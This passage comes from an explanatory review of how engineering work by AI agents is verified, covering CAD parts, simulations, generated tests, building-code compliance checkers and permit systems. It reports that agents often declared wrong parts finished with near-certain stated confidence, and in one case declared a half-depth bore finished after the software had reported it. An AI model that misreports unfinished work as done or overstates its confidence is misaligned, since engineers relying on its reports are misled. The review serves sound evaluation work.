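| Required measurement | 121 | 126 | 121 (96.0%) | 5 (3.2%) |
| Separate checker | 96 | 89 | 85 (95.5%) | 4 (2.6%) |

The rise from 64% to 96% somewhat overstates the benefit for an engineer who opens the file. In the single attempts, 33 of the 55 wrong declarations were for programs that had not produced a valid solid, which is easy to notice. Among declared parts that were valid solids, the share that were wrong fell from 18.3% to 4.0%.

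The 14.1% figure also has a wide 95% confidence interval, 5.8 to 24.4%, because the failures were concentrated in a few parts. The L-bracket and a plate with counterbored holes (holes with a wider recess for the bolt head) accounted for 19 of the 31 silent failures in the table.

Stronger models failed silently less often. In single attempts, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed silently 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 10%. When measurement was required, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got all 39 attempts right, although a model with a true failure rate of 7% would have about a 6% chance of the same result. By the time the study appeared, better models than the four it tested were available.

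### Changing only the rule for declaring a part finished

In an early version of the experiment, an agent could send a new program and declare it finished in the same message, which ended the attempt before the agent had seen any measurements of that program. The software now rejects such a declaration, returns the measurements and prompts the agent to confirm or revise.

Rodrigues and colleagues ran another 156 attempts with the same feedback but the old rule, to separate the effect of the rule from that of the feedback. The agents produced 14 silent failures, compared with 5 under the new rule, and 67.6% of their declarations were correct, compared with 96.0%. They got 64.1% of the parts right, the same share as in single attempts, compared with 77.6% under the new rule.

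The researchers attribute the improvement to the rule rather than to the feedback, but the two are hard to separate. Under the old rule, an agent that declares its first program finished makes only one attempt and never receives a measurement. The experiment shows that offering measurements isn't enough, and the new rule probably works because it makes the agent read them.

The fall in silent failures from 14 to 5 is only marginally significant on its own (p = 0.056), whereas the rise in correct declarations is very unlikely to be chance. Two of the four models ran under the old rule three months later than under the new one, and one of these, Claude Sonnet 4.6, ran through a different access service, so changes on the provider's side could explain some of the difference. Silent failures fell from 10 to 3 for the two models without that gap, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2, but rose from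 0 to 2 for Qwen3.7-Max.

### Why the separate checker declared fewer parts finished

The checker's approvals were about as reliable as the declarations of agents that measured their own parts, but it approved only 89 parts, while those agents declared 126 finished. In 53 of the 67 attempts the checker did not approve, there was no valid solid. Rodrigues and colleagues suggest that the programs crashed more often because the agent writing them received the checker's comments instead of the software's raw output.

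The remaining 14 attempts produced valid parts that the checker did not approve. Of those parts, 11 were correct and only three were wrong, while the checker approved four other wrong parts. All three roles used the same model, and the checker had almost the same measurements as the agents in the simpler arrangement, so it added little new information.

### Stated confidence

Each agent also had to give the probability that its part met every requirement. In single attempts, the average stated probability was 0.97, but only 64% of the parts were correct. DeepSeek V3.2 averaged 0.99 and got 36% right. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct parts, with attempts grouped by confidence. It was 0.32 for single attempts and 0.09 when measurement was required.

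Part of this improvement occurs because the calculation excludes attempts without a stated confidence. When measurement was required, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an average confidence of 0.93 and a calibration error of 0.10, so at least 83% of the included attempts must have been correct, compared with 62% of all its attempts. Qwen3.7-Max's confidence stayed at 1.0 even with measurement, whether the part was right or wrong.

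### A bore that stopped halfway

One of the five silent failures that remained under the new rule was a flanged bushing, a sleeve that fits around a shaft. The specification called for a 20 mm bore through the full 30 mm length, but DeepSeek V3.2's program cut it only 15 mm deep. This left π × 10² × 15 ≈ 4,700 mm³ of extra material in the part, and no shaft could pass through it. The part would look correct from the open end and would pass a check of the bore's diameter alone.

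The exact half probably comes from build123d's default of centring a cylinder on its reference point. If a program places a 30 mm cutting cylinder at the part's end face, half of the cylinder lies outside the part and only 15 mm of it removes material.

The software correctly reported that the bore was 15 mm long, and the agent's final message noted that this was half the required length. The agent still declared the part finished, with a confidence of 0.60. A rule that compared the reported length with the required 30 mm would have stopped it. Rejecting low-confidence declarations would also have caught this part, but the silent failures in the study had an average confidence of 0.93, so many others would have got through.

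### Errors in the grader

The grader had a similar gap at first. It did not check the depth of every hole, so it passed a plate whose holes went only 5 mm into 8 mm of material. After an engineering review, Rodrigues and colleagues added checks of hole depth, bolt positions, centre of mass and volume, and regraded 519 stored attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. Seventeen of the 18 were silent failures, over a third of the 48 silent failures in that collection. The grader could still be missing others that involve properties it doesn't check.

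To look for errors in the other direction, a mechanical engineer on the team judged 81 parts without seeing the grader's verdicts. He had not written the specifications or the grader. He agreed with the grader on 67 parts, and ten of the 14 disagreements concerned the L-bracket. Its specification gives a base of 60 × 40 mm and a wall 8 mm thick. The grader counted the wall as part of the 40 mm, while the engineer placed it outside, which makes the bracket 48 mm deep. The specification was unclear on this point, so an agent that chose the engineer's reading failed the check.

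On the other 62 parts, the engineer disagreed with the grader four times, and each time he would have passed a part that the grader failed. Without the L-bracket, the silent-failure rate is 11.1% for single attempts and 1.4% with required measurement, so the unclear specification raised both rates but did not cause the difference between them. Halving all the tolerances changed no verdict.

### When a simulation runs but represents another problem

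The 122 checks cover only geometry, so strength needs a separate analysis. In Hephaestus-CCX, people specified the forces for that analysis in advance, but agents can also set up the whole analysis themselves.

*Reliability by Architecture* (2026) lists the ways in which language models get simulation inputs wrong. The software may reject the input, which is easy to notice. A model may also combine settings that are each valid but don't fit together or don't match the request, for instance by assigning a material to the wrong region. The simulation can then finish and return believable numbers for a different problem. A completed run shows only that the software could solve the equations it received. The result answers the original problem only if the geometry, materials, supports and loads match the task and the agent reads the right result from the output.

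*FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025), an early benchmark, has 15 problems taken from tutorials for the simulation software COMSOL, each with a single number as its answer. Of the commands written by the best agent, which was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 88% ran, but only two of its answers counted as valid. One of these, 20 °C, was within 10% of the correct value of 18.3 °C. However, 20 °C is COMSOL's default temperature, so the agent had almost certainly not solved the problem.

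Shi and Zhang reported newer scores in *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (September 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, running in general-purpose coding tools, each solved 5 of the 15 problems, and DeepSeek V4 and Qwen3.5-Plus each solved 3. Shi and Zhang also credit the original FEABench system with 5, which doesn't match the results of Mudur and colleagues, so the two teams may have counted success differently.

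Shi and Zhang note that most simulation benchmarks test only whether the code runs. On four benchmarks that count a case as solved once the calculation converges, Claude Opus 4.6 solved all 54 cases. Scores can also be high under stricter scoring. On 110 fluid-flow cases scored by comparing the computed fields with a reference, the same model solved 96.4% when it had to read a relevant tutorial first and 80.9% without tutorials. Telling it to reflect on its files before running the solver made no difference.

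### Mechanisms that move, but wrongly

In *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry*, Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues (2026) measured on a larger scale how often generated simulations run and how often they are correct. Their benchmark, MecEng, has 84 types of task, such as simulating a pendulum, a four-wheeled car or a small wind turbine from a written description. Each type comes in 20 versions with random dimensions and other values. A program compares the bodies and joints in the result, their masses and stiffnesses, and their motion with those in an expert's model. The table covers the 1,000 tasks with rigid bodies, for which the language models received no feedback.

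| Model | Simulation ran | Motion matched the reference | All checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.7% | 96.1% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 91.5% | 86.0% |
| Average of the eight best open-weight models | 90.1% | 77.5% | 73.0% |

For the open-weight models, the gap between the first and last columns is 17.1 percentage points. Gerstmayr and colleagues describe the runs in this gap as having physical errors that are hard to detect. For Claude Opus 4.8, the gap is 8.3 percentage points, but less than half of it comes from motion that differed from the reference. In the other cases, the motion matched but the model failed a different check.

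Tasks with bodies that bend were harder, because the agent first has to generate each part with a suitable mesh and then assemble the parts. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 65.4% of them. In one task, the agent has to stand a table on the ground. The table's origin is in the middle of the tabletop, so the agent has to raise the table by the height of the legs plus half the thickness of the top. Many models left out the half thickness. With 700 mm legs and a 40 mm top, this mistake would put the feet 20 mm below the floor, and the solver would not report an error.

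Gerstmayr and colleagues report that the best model found about as many human errors in the task descriptions and reference solutions as it made itself on the rigid-body tasks.

### Models with the right structure and the wrong behaviour

*SimuVerity* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on Simulink, a program in which engineers build simulations of machines and control systems from connected blocks. The 101 tasks covered ten fields, from batteries to aircraft. Six agent systems attempted each task three times, and they could run simulations and revise their work. A Simulink model could receive a score only if its file existed, ran, and contained the required functions and connections. The evaluator then simulated it under conditions that the agent hadn't seen, such as a fault or a heavier load.

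| Agent system (October 2026) | File delivered | Runs | Has the required functions | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.7% | 86.5% | 76.9% | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.7% | 75.6% | 41.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.0% | 88.1% | 61.4% | 28.4 |

The difference between the top two is well within the margin of error. Each task's score is the product of up to six ratings, so a zero for accuracy makes the whole task zero, and the overall score is not the share of tasks solved. If the ratings were averaged instead, Claude Opus 4.8 would score 50.3. The scores reflect engineering judgement, because they correlated closely (0.94) with the ratings of two experts who assessed 30 models without seeing the scores.

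Structural similarity to the reference model was a poor guide to a model's score. Experts found that 39 of the models by Claude Opus 4.8 in one round had much the same structure as the reference, yet seven of these scored zero. One of the seven was a radar simulation with a familiar layout that gave wrong estimates of its targets' distance and speed. Two models with structures quite different from the reference scored 80 and 85.

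SimuVerity also tested the agent without the ability to run simulations, on ten tasks it normally did well. Its average score fell from 78.5 to 7.9, and it delivered a file in only 53% of attempts. The agent rarely produced a usable model without running the simulation, although running it doesn't prove that a model is right.

### A stress with the wrong sign

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that works in the FEA program Abaqus and checks its model after every step to catch set-up errors. After adding a support or a load, for instance, it first checks that the commands ran, then reads back the model's properties and looks at a rendered image to see whether the step represents the intended physics. The agent, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, attempted six standard problems three times each, and its answer was within 10% of the published value in 16 of the 18 runs. It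 passed all six runs on the two problems taken from FEABench.

However, the agent had help from a second AI system, based on the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, that acted as a supervising engineer. This reviewer did not have the published answers. It reviewed the agent's work 134 times and corrected it 27 times. Every correction concerned what the engineer had meant, such as the direction of a load or the shape in a drawing, rather than the software commands. Lei and colleagues did not test the agent without the reviewer or against a simpler system, so it is unknown how much the step-by-step checks contributed.

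In both failures, an error passed the check on its own step. In one run, two steps used different units. The agent noticed only when it extracted the result, and its attempted repair damaged the model. In the other run, the agent reported a stress of almost the right size but with the wrong sign, an error of −198%. The sign distinguishes tension, which opens cracks, from compression, which tends to close them. This error passed both kinds of check and the review.

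### Tests that agents write for themselves

An agent can also write its own tests, but these may repeat its mistakes. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave models five attempts at each of 17 finite-element programming tasks. They examined 249 completed attempts in which the agent had submitted wrong code after checking it. In 73.1% of these, the tests covered too little of the task. In 28.5%, the tests contained the same error as the code and so did not reveal it.

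Results also varied between repeated runs. Claude Opus 5, which could run and revise its code, had a 96.5% chance of producing at least one correct program in three attempts but only a 77.1% chance that all three were correct. The second figure matters more to an engineer who runs the agent once and can't recognise a wrong program.

Having one agent write the code and another write the tests raised the 77.1% to 88.8%. Hamdi and colleagues call this result exploratory. It contrasts with the CAD study, where a separate checker did not increase the number of correct parts, possibly because new tests produce new evidence, whereas the CAD checker reviewed measurements that the first agent could have read itself. Writing tests also seems to be a separate skill from writing code. Without feedback, the model that wrote the most correct code scored only 49.9% at writing tests that accept correct programs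 and reject faulty ones, while the best test writer scored 82.6%.

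## Compliance experiments: checking designs against written codes

Software that checks a design against a building code has to interpret the code before it can calculate anything. Shi, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning to improve large language model-based automated code compliance systems*, divide the work into four stages:

1. Interpret the rule: turn the clause into an exact condition.
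2. Prepare the building model: find the objects and measurements that the condition needs.
3. Run the rule on each object.
4. Report the result, ideally with the clause, the measured value and the object.

Shi and colleagues consider the first stage the hardest, but the second can also take a lot of work. According to Madireddy, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Driven Code Compliance Checking in Building Information Modeling*, users of existing tools often have to add missing data and correct errors by hand before a check can start.

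### A doorway clause as a computer rule

As a condition on a building model, the Australian clause on doorways through which hospital staff move patients in beds becomes:

- required width = 1,200 mm if corridor width < 2,200 mm, otherwise 1,070 mm
- pass if clear width ≥ required width, otherwise fail

Checking the rule requires knowing whether beds pass through the door, how wide the corridor is, and how wide the clear opening is. An IFC file may not contain any of these directly. The standard width property of an IFC door includes the frame. Software usually has to measure the corridor from the geometry, and whether beds pass through the door may appear only in the written brief.

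When a fact is missing, the checker needs a third verdict, "cannot determine". For a door that beds do pass through, the verdicts are:

| Clear width | Corridor width | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 mm | unknown | pass |
| 1,100 mm | 2.4 m | pass |
| 1,100 mm | 2.0 m | fail |
| 1,100 mm | unknown | cannot determine |
| 1,000 mm | unknown | fail |
| unknown | 2.4 m | cannot determine |

The missing corridor width matters only for doors between 1,070 and 1,200 mm. In general, a checker can try every value a missing fact might have. If they all lead to the same verdict, the checker can give that verdict without knowing the fact.

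A program that can return only "pass" or "fail" must return one of them even when the design lacks the data to decide. If it treats a missing door width as zero, it may reject a door that complies. A program that lists only violations is more dangerous, because a door with no recorded width is left off the list and so passes unnoticed.

*ARCHER* (Anand, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a system from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, uses five verdicts: PASS, FAIL, NA for exempt objects, ALERT for missing or invalid model data, and MANUAL_CHECK for cases that need human judgement. One rule requires parking spaces to be at least 2.4 by 4.8 m. The checker first returns ALERT for any unrecognised object type or storey name, exempts spaces on level 1 or above, and refers any space with a side of 10 m or more to a person, because a space that large is probably a modelling error. It then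 compares the dimensions of the remaining spaces with the minimum.

*From Point Clouds to Engineering Models* (2026), a benchmark for agents that turn 3D scans into building models, counts a missing required component as a failure because the agent's task was to supply it. A permit checker can't always do the same. If a model contains no fire extinguishers, the designer may have forgotten them or listed them in another document.

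### Exceptions and cross-references

Some clauses contain no number. Clause 1003.6 of New York City's building code, which *Visual Compliance via Executable Safety Rule Entailment* (2026) quotes, says that the required width of an escape route "shall not be diminished along the path of egress travel". To check a door against it, software has to trace the route, find the width that other clauses require, and confirm that no later point is narrower than that.

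*Automating Geometry-Intensive Compliance Checking in BIM* (Xiao, Koh and colleagues, 2026) describes how several clauses of a fire code together determine a room's exit requirements. The building's use sets the floor area to allow per person. Dividing the room's area by that figure gives the number of people, which determines how many exits the room needs and how wide they must be. At 1 m² per person, a 600 m² restaurant holds 600 people and needs three exit doors. At 30 m² per person, a warehouse of the same size holds 20 people and needs one. If the building model wrongly labels the restaurant as a warehouse, the room could pass the check with one exit door instead of three.

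Exceptions add conditions that each need their own data. The program that ARCHER generated for motorcycle bays exempts loading bays, electric-vehicle bays and bays in covered areas from the size limit. It has to identify the building, the type of bay, the storey and the surrounding space before it measures anything. Wrongly applying an exemption causes a false pass, so missing data about an exemption should also lead to "cannot determine". ARCHER handles rules separately and doesn't check for contradictions between them.

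### "Adequate" and other matters of judgement

A model answer in *Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (2026), which covers Hong Kong's fire code, requires the time available for a safe escape to exceed the time people need "by an appropriate margin". As a formula, this is

available time − required time ≥ margin

but the sentence gives no value for the margin. If smoke makes a hall unsafe after 8 minutes and people need 6 minutes to leave, the hall passes with a required margin of 1 minute and fails with 3 minutes. Software can calculate both times, but a person has to choose the margin. The benchmark describes a design review for this purpose, in which the team sets acceptance criteria before any detailed calculation. If a language model fills in the number itself, the result looks like a calculation but depends on the model's opinion.

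Rules with exact numbers can also require judgement, because a code may not say how to measure. Anand and colleagues compare four ways to measure a parking space, and none gives the right clear width when a column stands partly inside the space. One of their test cases is a space 5.05 m long on a floor with a 25° slope. Its length on the floor plan is only about 4.6 m, so a program that measures from the plan rejects it by mistake. Another is an arched glass door that is 1.84 m high at the sides and 2.28 m in the middle. The minimum height is 2 m, and the correct verdict in the test is MANUAL_CHECK.

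### Why accuracy alone is not enough

Studies of compliance checkers often report a single accuracy figure. If 90% of the doors in a building comply, a program that passes every door is 90% accurate but misses every violation. A useful evaluation therefore reports false passes and false rejections separately.

Shi and colleagues cite an older system, SNACC, whose results show missed violations and false alarms separately. It uses language-processing software to turn code clauses into logical rules, then applies them to a building model. On the concrete chapter of the 2009 International Building Code, it found 98.7% of the violations, and 87.6% of the violations it reported were real. At those rates, it would miss 13 of every 1,000 real violations (false passes) and raise about 140 false alarms. Having more false alarms than misses is safer, because a person can dismiss a false alarm but won't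 see a missed violation.

A system that reviews electrical drawings missed violations and reported false ones more often. *Intelligent Power Grid Design Review via Active Perception-Enabled Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the system found 80% of the grounding violations in 12 drawings, and that 75% of the violations it reported were real. It missed violations mainly because it misread text or because the symbols were ambiguous.

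### Fixed rules with a language model in front

Programmers can write each rule into a checking program by hand. The program then always produces the same result for the same inputs, but someone has to update it whenever the design code changes. Many commercial tools work this way, and Madireddy and colleagues criticise them as inflexible and hard to inspect.

Wan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Building Code Review*, kept fixed rules for the check and used a language model only to supply the inputs. Their agent calls COMcheck, the US Department of Energy's software for checking compliance with energy codes. When they asked for the lighting power allowance of a 500 m² bank, the agent identified the building type, area and edition of the standard, and COMcheck returned 3,019 W. They also tested a language model that read the energy code and answered directly, but judged the COMcheck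 version more rigorous.

COMcheck is a hard verifier, but it calculates from whatever the agent enters. If the agent chooses the wrong building type, COMcheck will correctly calculate the allowance for that wrong type. Converting units can also change a verdict. Wan and colleagues note that a threshold of 25,000 square feet in the American edition of the standard, or about 2,323 m², is 2,300 m² in the metric edition. A building of 2,310 m² is therefore above the metric threshold but below the American one.

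### Language models that write the checking code

A language model can also write the rule as a program, which then runs without the model. Engineers can inspect and test the program, and once they stop changing it, it is a hard verifier. Madireddy and colleagues had several language models write Python checks for Revit, a widely used BIM program. They report less work and better accuracy, but they tried the checks on only two buildings, a house and an office.

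Anand and colleagues tested ARCHER on ten requirements adapted from real codes of practice. For each one, experts wrote out the logic in plain language and labelled the objects in two building models. The system used one model, with 245 labelled objects across the ten requirements, to test and correct its program. The other model, with 270 objects, served as the final test. The score was

objects with the correct verdict / objects that the program or the experts labelled

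so an object that the program overlooked counted as an error.

Programs scored 47% on average across four language models when there were no labelled examples to test against. The average was 85% when one agent planned, one programmed and one tested in a fixed loop. GPT-5.5 reached 97.6%, and the open-weight model DeepSeek-v4-flash reached 95.4% at about a quarter of the cost. A much smaller setup that runs on a single desktop machine reached only 55.6%. The hardest requirements involved relations between many objects, such as which manholes a sewer connects or whether a room has a permitted escape route.

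These figures may be somewhat optimistic, because the paper's formula selects the program with the highest score on the final test. The score also doesn't separate false passes from harmless errors, such as an unnecessary ALERT. In one test case, an underground chamber is 2 m from a tree trunk, but the rule requires listed obstacles to be at least 3 m away. A program that leaves chambers off its list of obstacles would give this design a false pass.

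Small decisions in the generated code can also affect whether a design passes. ARCHER's published program for motorcycle bays includes a tolerance of 5 mm, so it accepts a width of 1.195 m although the stated minimum is 1.2 m. The tolerance may be reasonable, but an official would have to read several hundred lines of code to notice it.

Shi and colleagues trained a small model to write only the outline of a checking program. They used 664 clauses from Singapore codes for training and 68 for testing, with working programs from a real project as the reference answers. Reinforcement learning made the outlines up to 41% closer to the reference in wording and up to 21% closer in structure. The outlines contain no working rules, so programmers still have to complete them. The results don't show how often a finished checker would be right.

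### Language models that judge compliance themselves

Another approach is to give a language model the clause and the building data and ask whether the building complies. This works for clauses that nobody has programmed, but the answer can change with the model or the wording of the question.

Xiao and colleagues tested this approach on five building models: two apartment blocks, a dormitory, an office building and a factory. Experts wrote reference answers to 679 questions about fire safety, 137 of which asked whether something complied. A system of five agents based on DeepSeek-3.2 answered 75.2% of these 137 fully correctly, 10.9% partly correctly and 13.9% wrongly. A single agent answered 66.4% fully correctly with the same tools and none fully correctly with only basic tools. On a subset of the compliance questions, the five-agent system scored 85% with DeepSeek-3.2 but only 52% with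 the older GPT-4o.

The published results count right and wrong answers but don't separate the wrong ones into false passes and false rejections. In one example of an error, the question was whether an area needed two exits, and the system's answer was only that the area's one door was wide enough. In another, the system gave no required width for an exit door, on the grounds that it needed the room's area. The area, 80 m², was in the building model, and the correct width was 750 mm. A verdict of "cannot determine" is therefore safe only if the checker has looked for the data.

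If a project has only drawings, a model must first recognise the objects in them. Zhang, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Facility Enumeration for Building Compliance Checking*, use one program to find the doors on a floor plan and GPT-5 to count exits, toilets, kitchens and other facilities. They point out that a single miscount may be unacceptable. If a floor needs two exits, counting one exit twice would wrongly pass a floor that has only one, and missing an exit would wrongly fail a floor that has two. If a building needs 20 counts, each is right 98% of the time and errors are independent, all 20 will be right only 67% of the time.

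### Testing the checker

*From Point Clouds to Engineering Models* describes two kinds of control used to test the checker itself. Correct reference geometry must pass, and the same geometry with one minimal violation must fail. For the hospital doorway, the controls could be a 1,200 mm door and a 1,199 mm door in a narrow corridor. The researchers also had an expert judge 27 results across all nine rules without seeing the checker's verdicts.

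In *VerifierBench* (2026), language models wrote verifiers for the work of AI agents, and verifiers that rejected everything produced between 88% and 96% of the false rejections. Testing each verifier on one case that should pass and one that should fail would reveal any that reject or accept everything. Finding subtler errors, such as a missing exemption, requires a test for each branch of the rule.

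### A repair loop for 44 structures

The experiments so far evaluated only the checker. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, put a code checker in a loop with a design generator. Their system chooses the dimensions of beams, trusses and frames under two Chinese codes, one for concrete and one for steel. DeepSeek V4 runs its five agents, which design, analyse, evaluate, draw and report. Verification has three layers:

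1. **Solver:** ten standard problems test whether the finite-element software calculates correctly. Its results must be within 1% of textbook formulas, or within 2 to 3% of a separate analysis, usually in the commercial program ANSYS.
2. **Model:** before each analysis, the system checks that the structure has nodes, at least one restraint and a load. The user also sees a preview and confirms the dimensions, supports and loads.
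3. **Code:** after the analysis, a program compares the results with limits on deflection, stress and slenderness. The permitted deflection is span/250 for simple beams and trusses, span/200 for cantilevers, and span/300 for continuous beams and frames.

The automatic checks in the second layer are basic. A structure in a plane needs at least three restraints to stay in place, and a load half the correct size would also pass the checks. The preview should catch more errors, but a script replaced the user's responses in the experiments, so the experiments did not test whether people notice errors.

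If a design violates a limit, the system sends the language model the measured value, the limit and the direction of the change needed. In the paper's example, the deflection is 21% too large, and the instruction is to make the section deeper or use a stronger material grade. The deflection of a rectangular beam is inversely proportional to the cube of its depth, so increasing the depth by about 6.6%, for example from 600 mm to 640 mm, would be enough if the extra weight is small. The system then repeats the analysis, for up to ten rounds.

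Once a design passes, a second stage tries to improve it if its overall score for safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability is below 70 out of 100, or if its safety or economy score is too low. The model proposes three alternatives, and the system analyses each one and selects the one with the highest score.

Luo and colleagues ran each of the 44 cases ten times with the loop and ten times without it:

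| Structure | Cases | Cases that pass without the loop | Runs that pass with the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simply supported beams | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Cantilever beams | 8 | 8 | 100% |
| Continuous beams | 9 | 5 | 100% |
| Trusses | 6 | 0 | 100% |
| Frames | 9 | 0 | 93.3% |
| All | 44 | 25 (56.8%) | 98.6% |

The designs also used 5.8% less material on average, mainly because the loop reduced oversized members. The average of the lowest safety factors fell from 10.4 to 6.7. Such a high average is a poor guide to the weakest designs, because the average was highest when 43% of the cases failed.

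### Why extra agents did not help

The team also tried a single prompt to DeepSeek V4 and a single agent with all the tools. Both reached 56.8%, the same as the five agents without the loop. All three arrangements also used the same average amount of material, 1.423 m³, so their designs were probably nearly identical. The experiments ran at temperature zero, where a language model picks its most likely output, so the same model tends to choose the same dimensions. The extra agents analysed, scored and drew the design, but nothing they found changed it.

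Tests that removed parts of the full system support this explanation. On nine representative cases, compliance fell from 100% to 71.1% without the repair stage but stayed at 100% without the second stage. Removing the database of code clauses also had no effect on compliance. The citations help engineers trace a verdict, but the repairs didn't depend on them.

Of the 440 runs with the loop, six failed, all of them on frames. Luo and colleagues explain that the loop can resize a frame's members but not rearrange them, so larger members may not help if the layout distributes forces unevenly. This can't be the whole explanation, because each frame had ten runs and, with six failures overall, must have passed at least four times. The checker therefore accepted some set of dimensions for every layout, but the loop did not always find one within ten rounds.

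### How much the 98.6% shows

The main weakness of the experiment is that the same checker guides the repairs and scores the result. The loop continues until the checker finds no violation, so a high pass rate is partly built in. The checker covers flat structures that deform in proportion to their load, so it can't show, for example, whether a frame would buckle out of its plane. The 98.6% therefore measures compliance with this set of checks rather than with the two codes as a whole.

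*Vibe Building* (2026) also uses an external verifier in its design loop, but the researchers scored the designs on additional checks that the loop had not used. Between 77% and 91% of the designs passed the basic checks, depending on the language model. With one model, GLM 5.2 Fast, only 27% met the stricter standard. Only about half of the otherwise compliant designs satisfied a clause on construction details, which caused the largest loss.

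Luo and colleagues argue that compliance comes more from the verifier than from the language model. Their system also passed every run with Claude Sonnet 4.6, though on only five cases. *Vibe Building* supports their argument. In that study, the coding agent Codex, which judged its own designs, had pass rates from 14% to 83% depending on the language model behind it, while pass rates for the loop with an external verifier varied much less.

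The number of runs makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Without the loop, repeated runs at temperature zero gave identical scores, so they add no information about other designs. With the loop, the runs varied slightly but still covered the same 44 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would extend to about 3% if all 440 runs were independent, but to about 12% for one failure in 44 cases. Even the 44 cases are closely related, since many differ only in span or load.

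Luo and colleagues account for this in their main significance test, which compares cases instead of runs. The result (p = 7.6 × 10⁻⁶) matches 18 cases changing from fail to pass and none changing back. The improvement is clearly not due to chance, but it comes from only three types of structure.

A more basic problem with the paper's analysis of the two stages is that it puts some cases in the wrong group. It counts 23 cases as needing repair and 21 as already compliant and needing only refinement, but only 19 cases failed at first in the compliance results. The repair group includes eight simple beams that already passed, and the refinement group includes all nine continuous beams, four of which failed. The paper attributes 8.2 of the 11.8 points gained in the repair group to the repair stage and the other 3.6 to the second stage. Because both groups mix passing and failing designs, these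 figures don't show how much each stage contributes to either kind.

The rise in the overall quality score from 63.8 to 71.4 is not independent evidence either. Any violation caps the score at 60, so repairing a design can raise its score just by removing the cap. The second stage also selects designs by this score.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and offer three safeguards. The first is the set of solver benchmarks, and they also recalculated eight of the ten problems with separate code. The beam results differed by at most 0.2%. This is good evidence that the software solves simple structures correctly, but it doesn't test whether the checker applies all the relevant clauses. The second is to report measures outside the quality score, such as compliance, material use and safety factors. These avoid the score's subjective weights but still depend on the same analysis and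 checker. The third is a blind comparison by registered engineers, which the team left for future work.

The third safeguard is an explicit warning. When a design still fails after ten rounds, the system marks it as failed, lists the remaining violations and leaves the decision to an engineer. It flagged all six failed frames this way. But if a design violates a requirement that the checker doesn't cover, the system passes it without warning.

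## Automated code checking in permit offices

Researchers chose the buildings for the compliance experiments, but a permit office must handle whatever applicants submit. Its approval allows construction to begin. The table shows the status of three public systems with automated checks in 2026.

| | CORENET X, Singapore | PreCheck, Los Angeles County | Building Registry, Estonia |
|---|---|---|---|
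| Submission format | Building model in a local version of IFC | PDF drawings | Building model in IFC |
| Automated checks | Data quality; checks of regulations still to come | Zoning and some building-code clauses | 47 checks on housing, fire safety and accessibility |
| Who runs the checker | Government | Archistar, a private company | Government |
| Who decides | Government agencies | County staff | Municipal staff |
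| Use | Mandatory portal for large new projects | Voluntary pilot | Four permits by May 2026 |

### Singapore's first plan checkers

Singapore's Ministry of National Development launched CORENET (Construction and Real Estate Network) in 1995 to move the building industry's paperwork online. One of its aims was to check plans automatically. AECbytes' *CORENET e-PlanCheck* describes the first attempt, BP-Expert, as unsuccessful. The program worked from two-dimensional drawings, covered few clauses and could not handle inconsistent data.

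Its successor, e-PlanCheck, began in September 2000 and used IFC models instead. IFC represents a flat only as a collection of rooms. To check that no point in a flat was more than 20 m from the exit, the software needed a further layer, FORNAX, from the Singapore company novaCITYNETS. FORNAX listed the rooms, found the point in each room farthest from its doors, and calculated the distance from there to the flat's exit door.

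Even short clauses were hard to check. One required no handrail on staircases with five risers or fewer, but most building models represented a staircase as a single volume, so the software had to work out the number of risers from its shape.

By 2005, e-PlanCheck covered parts of the fire code, the building control regulations and the accessibility rules, and was in industry trials. Applicants used a separate tool to add information missing from their models, and officials opened the model in a viewer to verify the results. Developers in Norway and New York City ran pilots on the same platform with their own rules. According to AECbytes, experts would probably still have to check the finer points by hand.

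PUB, Singapore's water agency, later introduced a narrower tool. *Towards Zero Resubmissions* describes a voluntary checker that aimed to return results within 24 hours, and PUB gave priority to plans that had passed. Designers had to select the applicable rules themselves, so a plan could pass even if it violated a rule they had failed to select.

### CORENET X: a new process before new checks

Under CORENET X, the current system, agencies review a submission together and send one consolidated response (Building and Construction Authority [BCA], 2025). Designers used to deal with each agency separately and reconcile the answers. BCA's *Technological Enablers* also describes software that compares an amended model with the approved one, so designers no longer have to mark every change by hand.

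Automated checking of regulations was part of the plan from the start. A government introduction to the project, *CORENET X*, promised that designers could check their models against the requirements of seven agencies before submission. BCA describes a more modest aim, to verify "straightforward" requirements that concern geometry and space. CORENET X's *Model Checker* divides the work into three kinds of check:

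1. **File:** is the IFC file intact and in a current version?
2. **Quality:** does the model contain the mandatory properties, and do the models from different disciplines line up?
3. **Regulations:** does the design comply with selected clauses, such as those on headroom or the size of bicycle parking spaces?

By June 2026, Singapore had been working on automated code checking for three decades, but *About Submission Portal*, which describes its new CORENET X portal, still listed only the quality check as available, with the regulatory check to follow.

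Data quality should be checked first because the regulatory check covers a clause only when the model contains the necessary information. A door with no recorded fire rating, for example, would not be checked against a rule about fire ratings. The quality check prevents this only if its list of mandatory properties includes every property that the rules need.

The Model Checker is a supplementary tool, and the agencies still decide on approval. According to BCA's *Circular for updates to CORENET X implementation plan*, new projects with a floor area of at least 30,000 m² had to use the portal from 1 October 2025. The circular also set dates in 2026 and 2027 for all other projects, but BCA scaled back that plan in July 2026. BCA expects CORENET X to shorten approvals.

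### Los Angeles after the January 2025 fires

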